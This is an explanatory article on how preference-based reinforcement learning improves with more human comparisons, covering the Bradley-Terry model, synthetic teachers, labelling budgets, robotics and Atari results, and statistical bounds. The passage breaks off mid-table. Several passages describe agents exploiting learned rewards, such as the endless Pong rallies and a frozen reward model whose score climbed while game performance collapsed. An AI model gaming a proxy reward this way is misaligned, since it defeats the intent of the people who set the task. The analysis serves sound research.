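# How preference-based reinforcement learning scales with the amount of human feedback

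## How an agent learns from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot or the screen of a video game, and takes an action. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a run. The record of observations and actions in a run is called a trajectory.

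Somebody has to program that reward. A game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a function of a robot's sensors that measures how well it scrambles an egg. An approximate formula is risky because agents trained on one often collect the reward without doing the task. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people instead look at two short pieces of the agent's behaviour and say which is better, and the training software infers a reward from their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two independent papers of 2011. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback", familiar from the training of language models, came later and now usually covers other kinds of feedback as well.

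Each comparison takes a person's time, while simulated experience is easy to generate, so the method's usefulness depends heavily on how much the agent improves with each additional comparison. The number of comparisons a project can collect is its labelling budget.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the version that most later work starts from. Using human ratings directly as the reward was hopeless for them, since an agent can need thousands of hours of experience and someone would have to watch all of it. They put a second neural network, the reward model, in between. Human answers train the reward model, which then scores every step the agent takes. People ended up judging less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The loop runs like this:

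1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The software cuts segments out of them, clips of one to two seconds, and shows two segments to a person.
3. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot tell. The software throws away the "can't tell" cases and stores the rest.
4. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers stored so far.
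5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores, and the loop starts again.

The steps run in parallel, so the agent never waits for a person. The hired annotators received short instructions to look at both clips and "select the one in which better things happen", ignoring how the agent got there.

### From answers to a reward

An answer is not a number, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of segment A, and $R(B)$ the same for segment B. The model assumes that a person prefers A with probability

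$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose the summed rewards are 3 for A and 2 for B. Then $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so the chance that the person picks A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that such predictions match the stored answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

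$$\text{loss} = -\mu \ln P(A \succ B) - (1-\mu) \ln P(B \succ A)$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ for a tie. In the example, the answer "A" gives a loss of 0.31, the answer "B" gives 1.31, and a tie gives 0.81. Training then changes the gap between the two sums in proportion to $\mu - P(A \succ B)$. The answer "A" widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, "B" narrows it with a weight of 0.73, and a tie narrows it with a weight of 0.23, until the two segments score the same. An answer that the model already predicted therefore changes little. This is an early hint of why gains shrink: the better the reward model gets, the fewer answers surprise it.

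Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. Without the cap, a single wrong key press on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss.

Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Sums of 103 and 102 give the same 73% as sums of 3 and 2, so no number of answers can distinguish the two pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the score as fixed only up to a constant shift, and *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) makes the same point for rewards that attach to whole trajectories. A constant added to every step cancels only if both segments have the same number of steps, so experimenters compare clips of equal length.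 They also rescale the learned rewards, typically to an average of zero, before training the policy on them. If a run can end early, the arbitrary constant affects the policy, because a positive constant makes it worthwhile to keep the run going and a negative one makes it worthwhile to end it. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason, which was that the endings leaked information about the goal.

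People's preferences can violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores reproduces those answers. Pukdee and colleagues proved that in such cases the fitting procedure finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs people are asked to compare, and collecting more answers about the same mix of pairs will not correct a bad selection.

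### Asking throughout training or only beforehand

In their simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of all comparisons before training began, using clips of an untrained policy. They then reduced the rate of new comparisons in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of frames so far. The rate falls to half its starting value by frame 2 million and to a tenth by frame 18 million. Early comparisons are important because a policy that starts out on a poor reward model may permanently settle into bad habits, but new ones are still needed later, as the policy improves and reaches situations that no early clip contained.

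Most later systems either copied this falling rate or kept the rate constant, and the choice seems to matter little. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, compared constant, falling and rising rates using the same total number of questions. In most environments, neither the falling nor the rising rate brought a big gain over the constant one.

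An agent can learn the wrong behaviour if the questions stop altogether early in training. Online feedback is collected throughout training, on the agent's current behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their answers at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the policy maximised that part.

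*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter setting, in which the agent learns entirely from a stored collection of old behaviour and never acts in the environment during training. The Pong agent kept playing during training, and only the answers it learned from were fixed. Curves of performance against budget from the offline and online settings are not interchangeable, because an extra answer offline can only improve the scoring of behaviour already in the collection, while online it can also steer the agent towards behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

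### Synthetic teachers

In most experiments in this field, a synthetic teacher compares the segments instead of a person. The teacher is a program that adds up the task's programmed reward over each segment and reports which total is higher. The agent has no access to this reward, which is called the true reward.

Collecting the answers from people would take too long. Lee and colleagues ran each of their configurations ten times, with budgets of up to 2,000 questions on one of their tasks. At three seconds an answer, a person would need nearly 17 hours to cover a single configuration at that budget, and the team tested dozens. Researchers also can't look up a real person's reward function, so they would have nothing exact to score the trained agent against.

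A teacher that never errs is unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues gave theirs adjustable faults. One setting multiplies the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. At 0, the teacher picks at random. At 1, it prefers a segment worth 3 over a segment worth 2 in 73% of cases, and at 5, in 99%. Other settings make the teacher reverse a fixed share of its answers, give more weight to the end of a segment, declare ties between similar segments, or skip pairs in which neither segment shows good behavior.

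Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) observe in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that most preference research in robotics still relies on perfect teachers because of cost, and that the absence of noise can hurt the learning of true preferences. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why this can happen. A perfect teacher gives the same answer whether the two options score 3 and 2 or 30 and 2. A noisy teacher occasionally reverses close pairs but almost never lopsided ones, so the frequency of reversals carries information about the size of the gap.

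On the evidence so far, these programs stand in for people tolerably well. In *MENTOR* (2024), human and synthetic answers disagreed 10% to 20% of the time but had a similar effect on learning in the two tasks compared. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents averaged 78.6 points with a synthetic teacher and 75.5 with people, though the score for a simulated two-legged walker fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for testing with real people because earlier work had found that human answers can change how algorithms compare. Synthetic curves are therefore decent evidence of how performance improves with more feedback, but weaker evidence of which of two closely matched methods a team should use with human feedback.

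### Three ways to count a budget

"A thousand labels" can mean several things. The plainest unit is the answer: one question, one reply, count one.

If a person ranks five segments from worst to best, the software can read ten ordered training pairs off the list, including derived pairs, which it never asked about. Choi and colleagues measured feedback efficiency, the number of training pairs per answer, and found that it reached 11.3 for long ranked lists, compared with exactly 1 for separate comparisons. But the ranked lists had lower sample diversity, the number of different segments seen per answer. They showed about half a segment per answer, because placing one segment takes several comparisons, while separate comparisons show two new segments each time.

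Ranking groups of states produces training pairs much faster than ranking individual states. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) let people circle clusters of similar states and rank the clusters. Ranking five clusters of 20 states yields 4,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not expect a proportional speed-up, because many of those pairs are nearly identical. When a method derives pairs this way, the number of training pairs overstates how much feedback people gave.

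Christiano and colleagues preferred to measure feedback in human time, the seconds or hours that people spend answering. This is the fairest of the three units when the questions differ in kind, and it can change how studies compare. They used about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had asked about whole trajectories, but less than ten times the human time, because their clips were short.

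The clearest measured reversal comes from outside reinforcement learning. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, trained a program to classify words as positive or negative. They took response times from paid participants and simulated the answers from human ratings. Picking the most extreme word out of ten beat picking it out of three when they counted questions, and lost when they counted seconds. Their figures for sets of four words show the same squeeze. The last column here multiplies the two before it:

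| Question | Seconds per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking beats picking by a factor of almost two and a half when measured by number of questions, but does slightly worse when measured by time. The difference in time is small enough to call a draw, and with ten words, ranking stayed ahead on both measures in the same study. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) reports a small user test in which participants answered about 15 pairwise questions a minute but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. The same number of ranking or clustering answers would therefore have taken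 at least 50% longer.

Total human time doesn't account for how much of the work can be done in parallel. Ten people can answer separate comparisons at once, but each comparison in a ranked list depends on the one before. Choi and colleagues concede that their method could take more elapsed time for this reason.

### How experimenters score the trained agent

The reward model's own score is useless as a measure of success, since the policy trained to maximise it. Experimenters run the finished policy and add up the true reward instead. To compare tasks with different scales, Lee and colleagues divide by what an agent earns when it trains on the true reward directly:

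$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return with learned reward}}{\text{average return with true reward}}$$

If an agent collects 800 points and the reference agent collects 1,000, the agent's score is the ratio of the two, 0.8. Plotting this score against the feedback budget shows how performance scales with feedback. The ratio makes sense only when returns are positive. If the agent loses 20 points and the reference agent loses 10, the ratio is 2 even though the agent did worse. For robotic manipulation, such as pressing a button or closing a box, the usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task.

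An agent that learns from comparisons can outperform the reference agent, which learns from the true reward. On one button-pressing task, Choi and colleagues' agent succeeded in 79% of attempts after 500 answers, while the reference agent succeeded in 56%. A learned reward sometimes gives credit for useful intermediate steps that the true reward ignores, which makes the task easier to learn.

Choi and colleagues cite earlier findings that standard offline algorithms can learn good policies from D4RL, a widely used collection of stored behaviour, even when the reward is random, zero or negative. If performance on such data stays flat as the number of answers grows, that might mean either that 100 answers were enough or that the answers made no difference. They therefore built a new collection on which a wrong reward does lead to a bad policy. Most existing methods did poorly on it, even with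 1,000 answers.

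## Performance as the number of comparisons grows in robotics and games

### Simulated robots

The early evidence comes from Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks. The agents learned to balance pendulums, reach for a target, and move forward in bodies such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each task, the researchers did five runs each with 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons labeled by a synthetic teacher, and one run with 700 comparisons labeled by people.

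On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 synthetic answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their progress was less steady. At three to five seconds an answer, a person would need 35 to 58 minutes to give that many. With 1,400 answers, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Doubling the number of answers helped little because there was little left to gain. The goals were also easy to learn, since the true rewards are simple formulas, at most quadratic in the robot's positions and speeds. The team acknowledged that a simpler reward model could have learned them.

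The learned reward was probably easier to learn from than the true reward, as in Choi and colleagues' button-pressing task. This matters because real algorithms get a limited amount of practice, whereas a perfect learner could do no better than with the true reward. Each comparison in these tasks covers 1.5 seconds of behaviour and doesn't show which moment made one segment better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore assigns reward to everything that usually leads to a high reward. People can also deliberately favour behaviour that helps the agent learn. On the ant task, human answers clearly produced better results than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less helpful.

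Later work filled in the curve at both smaller and larger budgets. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, tested PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that many later papers use as their baseline. Their walking and running tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies, and a synthetic teacher that never erred gave the answers. Their score is the normalised return, averaged over the whole training run, so an agent that learns late scores below 1 even if it ends up equally good. These are the averages of ten runs:

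| Task | 50 answers | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Whether the gains shrink depends on how one measures them. The walker's score rose by 0.26 per hundred answers between 50 and 100 answers, but by only 0.02 per hundred, about a twelfth as much, between 500 and 1,000. The gain per doubling of the number of answers, however, stayed between 0.11 and 0.18. The doubling from 50 to 100 closed about a sixth of the remaining gap to a score of 1, and the doubling from 500 to 1,000 closed about two fifths. The walker's curve therefore flattens mainly because the agent has less room left to improve. The cheetah's curve levels off below 1. The four-legged robot's scores typically varied by about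 0.2 from run to run, so its curve supports few conclusions.

Robot arms need far more answers. Metcalf and colleagues tested 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 answers on Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The scores for pressing a button were 0.37, 0.48, 0.66 and 0.72, which follow the familiar flattening curve. The scores for sweeping an object into a hole were 0.15, 0.17, 0.28 and 0.53, so an extra thousand answers raised the score about three times as much between 10,000 and 20,000 answers as between 2,500 and 5,000. Averaged across the study's six kinds of synthetic teacher, most of which had built-in faults, growth on the sweeping task was steepest between 5,000 and 10,000 answers and then slowed. A curve can evidently start flat, climb and flatten again. Anyone who had stopped at 5,000 answers would have wrongly concluded that more feedback hardly helps with sweeping.

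Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, tested the walker again with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 answers. Every method improved as the budget grew, and STAR, their own method, did best at every budget. On three walking and running tasks, with budgets between 100 and 1,000 answers, STAR averaged 88% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, against 70% for PEBBLE. On three Meta-World tasks, two with 100 answers and one with 4,000, the figures were 100% and 36%. An agent can match the reference agent without reliably solving the task, and STAR succeeded in only 65% of its attempts to open a window.

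The early results have held up fairly well in simulation. Gains from extra answers still shrink on the walking tasks, but they do so after fewer answers than in 2017, because better training methods help most when answers are scarce. Metcalf and colleagues' method, which also trains the reward model to predict the robot's next state, raised the walker's score from 0.21 to 0.62 with 50 answers, but only from 0.85 to 0.90 with 1,000. As in the earlier work, it also outperformed training on the true reward, with the four-legged robot scoring 1.1 with 500 answers and 1.3 with 2,000. Bai and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, using readings of the robot's state rather than camera images, and they name physical robots as a next step.

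All these curves use a true reward to measure performance, but the method is meant for goals that nobody can program. Christiano and colleagues taught the hopper to do backflips with 900 answers and the cheetah to run on one leg with 800. In a driving game, they used 1,300 to teach a car to stay level with the traffic. The researchers gave these answers themselves, in under an hour for each of the two robots. Bai and colleagues used 50 human answers for each of four new behaviours, including a hopper's backflip. Both teams presented videos of the backflips but no scores, so it's hard to say whether the one learned from 50 answers is as good as the one learned from 900.

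### Atari games

In Atari games, the value of additional comparisons varies widely by game. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven games with up to 5,500 comparisons. In the shooting game BeamRider and in Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward. Agents took longer to get near that level in Seaquest and Q\*bert. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never got near it.

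In one special case, the driving game Enduro, the agent that learned from people's answers beat the one trained on the true reward. The agent has to overtake other cars, which it rarely manages by driving at random, so even training on the true reward went badly, as did training on synthetic answers. People, however, tended to favour any progress towards overtaking.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran six of these games again with a different algorithm for the policy. Christiano and colleagues had used A3C, which adjusts the policy directly. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. They put the two sets of game scores side by side:

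| Game | A3C, 3,300 answers | A3C, 5,500 answers | DQN, 3,400 answers | DQN, 6,800 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

With A3C, the larger budget made no difference in four of six games and more than doubled the score in Q\*bert. With DQN, doubling the budget helped a lot in Breakout, but scores fell in BeamRider and Q\*bert. The numbers are rough because each team made only three runs per setting with synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues also mention a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels", compared with 20 in this table.

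The cap on training data is another reason to expect little change between the two A3C columns. The reward model in those runs trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so after the first 3,000, new answers replaced old ones. The extra budget kept the reward model up to date with the agent's current play but didn't enlarge its training set.

### Where more answers did nothing

Ibarz and colleagues' main experiment covered nine games. They chose three of them, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because agents have trouble scoring any points in them. The full schedule had 6,800 answers, with 500 collected before training and the rest collected at a falling rate during it. Shorter schedules divided both amounts by 2, 4 or 6, for totals of 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 answers.

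They ran each schedule with and without demonstrations, recordings of an expert playing the game. With demonstrations, the agent first learned to imitate the expert, then trained on the reward model's scores with the recordings still in its memory. In one variant, the software also produced training pairs without human feedback by pairing each clip of the early agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

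Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye with any number of answers, and more answers did not improve performance in Hero. With demonstrations, extra answers improved performance in all three games. The recordings for Montezuma's Revenge amount to about 20 minutes of expert play, while the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours at the 750 answers an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. Agents in that game needed the recordings to make progress, even with the full schedule of comparisons.

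Demonstrations also reduced the number of answers needed in games where the agent could already score. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 answers outperformed one with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A fifth of the demonstrations, often a single playthrough, gave a clear improvement, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

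Demonstrations didn't always help. In Enduro, the expert averaged only 641 points, while the trained agents scored well over a thousand. Imitating the expert held the agent back, and additional human comparisons raised the score only when there were no demonstrations. In Private Eye, by contrast, agents that only imitated the expert beat agents that also learned from comparisons, unless the training pairs that needed no human labeling were included.

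Even agents given 6,800 synthetic answers, demonstrations and automatically labeled pairs scored below agents given demonstrations and the true reward in seven of the nine games. The gap was modest in BeamRider (4,100 points against 5,170) and much larger in Seaquest (500 against 12,400). Ibarz and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven, because the answers covered less than 1% of the agent's experience and the true reward covered all of it. Still, agents trained with 700 answers on simulated robots had nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and that result did not carry over to most of these games.

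### Why a curve goes flat

An agent may stop improving with more answers because it never reaches behaviour worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, almost all of a beginner's clips contain zero points, so the synthetic teacher labels nearly every pair a tie, which teaches nothing to a reward model that already scores both clips equally. If one clip in a thousand contained any points, about one pair in 500 would, and only about 14 of 6,800 answers could teach the reward model what earns points. If the agent never scores, no number of answers can teach the reward model this. Demonstrations fix the problem by taking the agent to places where the clips differ.

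A human could in principle do better than the synthetic teacher here by favouring the clip that looks more promising, as people did in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators did seem to reward exploration in particular directions, but this led agents to get stuck repeating fruitless moves.

A curve may also stay flat because the reward model can't make good use of the answers. In Metcalf and colleagues' walker experiments, when the agent learned from camera images instead of readings of the robot's state, PEBBLE's score rose only from 0.06 with 50 answers to 0.11 with 1,000. Training the reward model to also predict the next state raised those scores to 0.18 and 0.68. The number of answers and the policy algorithm were the same, so a shortage of feedback can't explain PEBBLE's flat curve.

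Ibarz and colleagues checked for misfit more directly by plotting the learned reward against the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line, and with synthetic answers, most games came reasonably close. The reward model's prediction error was a poor guide to how well the agent played. In Enduro the error was more than four times the lowest possible value, yet the agent played well. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously, so many pairs of clips differ by a single point. The reward model couldn't predict which of those clips would be preferred, but it had learned that crashes are bad.

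A perfect teacher's answers also don't show how large a reward is. The reward model can learn the size only if its training pairs happen to link small rewards to large ones through those in between. Ibarz and colleagues blame this for part of the failure in Seaquest, where bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth much more than shooting enemies. The rest of the failure came from their own setup, which hid the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. An agent that stayed underwater until its air ran out lost less to the penalty than it gained from the extra shooting time, so it never learned to surface. More answers from the same teacher would have reinforced this behavior.

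Finally, the policy may fail to maximise the learned reward even when that reward is good. Training the same algorithm on the true reward tests for this. A3C fails at Enduro even with the true reward, so its two zeros in the table are not evidence about the value of comparisons. In Breakout, by contrast, Ibarz and colleagues' algorithm scored 310 with the true reward and 85 with the learned one, so something about the learned reward limited its score.

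These causes can also occur together. Bai and colleagues' method has one safeguard against an overconfident reward model and another against a policy that overestimates future rewards. On the running cheetah task with 100 answers, the agent's return was 492 with neither safeguard, 580 with only the reward-model safeguard, 609 with only the policy safeguard, and 714 with both. Each safeguard raised the return by more than 100 points when the other was already in place.

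### When the answers arrive

Two agents can receive the same number of answers and perform very differently. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, agents that received all 700 answers at the start generally did worse than agents that received 700 over the course of training. In Atari, agents that received 5,000 early answers also did worse than agents that received 5,500 spread over training, and the extra 500 answers are far too few to explain results like the endless Pong rallies.

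Smaller departures from the schedule may matter too. On the hopper task, progress was irregular because one hired annotator did not follow the planned schedule. In Atari, human answers often worked only as well as a set of synthetic answers 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues list uneven working hours among the possible reasons, since answers given in a burst cover only the narrow range of behaviour the agent shows at that time.

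Ibarz and colleagues also tested the importance of timing by freezing the best reward model from a full run, which had learned from 6,800 answers, and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had developed alongside them, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed, a case of over-optimisation in which the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. When people keep giving answers, they see clips of such behaviour as soon as it becomes common and can mark it down, which is impossible with a frozen model.

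Freezing a reward model is not always harmful. Metcalf and colleagues also froze reward models and trained new agents on them. On the walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the originals. On the four-legged robot, new agents trained on the team's improved reward models did better than the originals at budgets above 200 answers, and learned faster than agents with the true reward. With ordinary PEBBLE reward models, the outcome on that robot depended on the budget. The tasks may account for the difference. Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate over short stretches than over long ones, and that agents could exploit this in games where the exact timing of a reward matters. Steady walking gives agents fewer chances to do so.

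### Benchmarks on which the answers hardly matter

Offline agents can do well on the D4RL benchmark even when trained with the wrong reward, so some published D4RL results aren't evidence of how performance scales with feedback. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in various standard datasets with zero or another constant. On many of these datasets, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained with the true reward, or better.

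Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the sign of the rewards, so that good behaviour counted as bad. On the hopper task, the agents often still outperformed the policy that had generated the data. The researchers found similar results with five offline algorithms and dozens of datasets.

Their explanation has two parts. An offline algorithm can't try out an action that is missing from the recordings, so it guards against unpleasant surprises by giving such actions a low estimated value. This is known as pessimism. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, whatever reward $\tilde r$ it receives:

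$$\max_{\text{policy}} \; \text{total } \tilde r \quad \text{subject to staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

The other part is a bias in the recordings. Recordings often end early when something goes wrong, such as when a robot falls over, so the long ones are mostly of robots that stayed upright. A policy that has to stay within the recorded behaviour for as long as possible will also stay upright. If every policy that meets this condition is good at the task, the choice of reward makes no difference.

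Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings end early if the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Agents trained with offline reinforcement learning reached the key whether the rewards were zero, random or reversed. An agent that copied the recorded actions failed.

On one collection of recorded two-legged walking that mixes expert and mediocre runs, Bai and colleagues report that five methods that learned from 100 human answers scored between 108.3 and 110.1. Two algorithms with the true reward scored 107.8 and 110.0. The five methods' scores may depend more on the recordings than on the answers, and a constant reward might have done just as well.

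Shin and colleagues found that the reward does matter when the recordings show highly varied behaviour or cover several different tasks. They also built new tasks, including one in which the recordings show a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze, and the person wants it to circle the maze anticlockwise. No recording contains a full lap, so the agent has to piece one together from fragments, and only the reward learned from the person's answers favours doing so.

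Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to show how much of the score comes from the recordings alone. The score with a wrong reward is a better baseline than zero for a curve of performance against the number of human answers. If an agent scores 105 with a constant reward, 108 with 100 answers and 110 with the true reward, the answers supplied three of the five points that depended on the reward, or 60%. Dividing 108 by 110 would overstate their contribution as 98%.

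## What statistical theory predicts about each further comparison

An agent can stop improving for reasons specific to its task or training method, as in the games where it never scored a point. But gains would also shrink for a more general statistical reason, even if training worked perfectly. A reward model estimates numbers from yes-or-no answers, and the accuracy of such estimates improves more and more slowly as answers are added.

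### How much one answer can teach

Leaving ties aside, a comparison has two possible outcomes, so an answer carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. If the reward model predicts that segment A will win with probability $p$, the answer carries on average

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits. That is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.84 when it is 73%, and 0.08 when it is 99%. The average answer therefore carries less as the reward model improves.

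Some of that information is noise. Suppose two segments differ by one point, but the software has no evidence about which is better. It predicts 50%, so the answer carries a full bit. But under the Bradley-Terry model the worse segment wins 27% of the time, so 0.84 bits of uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew which segment was better. Only the other 0.16 bits help determine which one is better. With a five-point gap, 0.94 bits would. Each comparison of a close pair therefore adds little because the answer is noisy, and lopsided pairs add almost nothing once the software can predict the winner.

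### The square-root law

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the consequences for a simple kind of reward, a weighted sum of known features such as a robot's speed and height. The answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the software finds the weights by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If the comparisons between them test every feature, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

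$$\text{error} \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- The error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted reward gap, taken over the pairs that people compared.
- $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of answers.
- $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.
- $C$ is a fixed number, the same for every problem.
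- $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{G} + e^{-G})$, where $G$ is the largest reward gap that two options can have. (The published lemma has half this gap in the exponents, but its proof uses the full gap.)

With 20 features and a 5% risk, $d + \ln(1/\delta)$ is about 23. The square root of 23 divided by the number of answers is 0.152 for 1,000 answers, 0.076 for 4,000 and 0.038 for 16,000. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the error, so the first halving takes 3,000 extra answers and the next takes 12,000. Near 4,000 answers, one more answer reduces the error by only an eighth as much as it did near 1,000.

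The proof compares the loss function's tilt with its curvature. Random answers tilt the loss slightly, which moves its lowest point away from the true weights. This tilt shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$ because independent mistakes partly cancel. The lowest point moves less when the loss curves upwards more sharply around it. The least possible curvature is $\gamma$, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest gap, where the curve is flattest.

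That slope makes the constant much worse when rewards are far apart. When the largest gap grows from 1 to 5, $\gamma$ falls from 0.197 to 0.0066. The bound on the number of answers needed for a given error grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so it rises about 870-fold. This is a worst case, because the proof treats every pair as if it had the largest gap.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee that the policy's shortfall shrinks faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$ on every problem of this kind. A better way of fitting the same answers can therefore reduce the constant factor in the guarantee but can't improve its square-root rate.

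Results for three simulated robots come surprisingly close to this rule. In Metcalf and colleagues' tests of PEBBLE, going from 50 to 1,000 answers cut the walker's distance from a perfect score of 1 by a factor of 5.3, the cheetah's by 5.0 and the four-legged robot's by 4.4. The rule predicts a factor of 4.5, the square root of 20. Some of this agreement may be luck, since those agents used neural networks and the score was an average over the whole training run. On the robot arm's sweeping task, eight times as many answers cut the distance by a factor of only 1.8, while the rule predicts 2.8.

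An agent often needs only the order of its options, not the exact gaps between them. Pukdee and colleagues note that a reward model still ranks a pair correctly if its error is smaller than the true gap. In a simulation with 16 items, they compared an evenly spaced set of scores with an unevenly spaced set that put the items in the same order. With few comparisons, the model learned the order much more accurately from the evenly spaced scores, but the difference narrowed as comparisons were added. A few comparisons are enough to rank pairs with large gaps, and later ones help separate near-ties, where the agent loses little by choosing wrongly.

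### Answers about the wrong behaviour

The error in Zhu and colleagues' formula is an average over the pairs that people compared, and a policy may behave quite differently from what those pairs show. To bound the policy's shortfall, they multiply the error by a coverage factor, which measures how well the comparisons test the features of the best policy's behaviour. Suppose 1,000 comparisons test a robot's speed and only 10 test its posture. If the differences are of similar size, the weight on posture will be about ten times less certain than the weight on speed, and another 1,000 comparisons of speed will not make the weight on posture more certain. Comparisons of behaviour that the final policy never shows help only if that behaviour shares features with what the policy does.

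Poor coverage can produce a bad policy even with unlimited answers, as Zhu and colleagues showed with an example of four options and three features. The third feature is zero for every option, so only the first two weights matter, and their true values are −1 and 0.1.

| Option | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | $n-1$ against option 2 |
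| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | $n-1$ against option 1, one against option 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | one against option 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | none |

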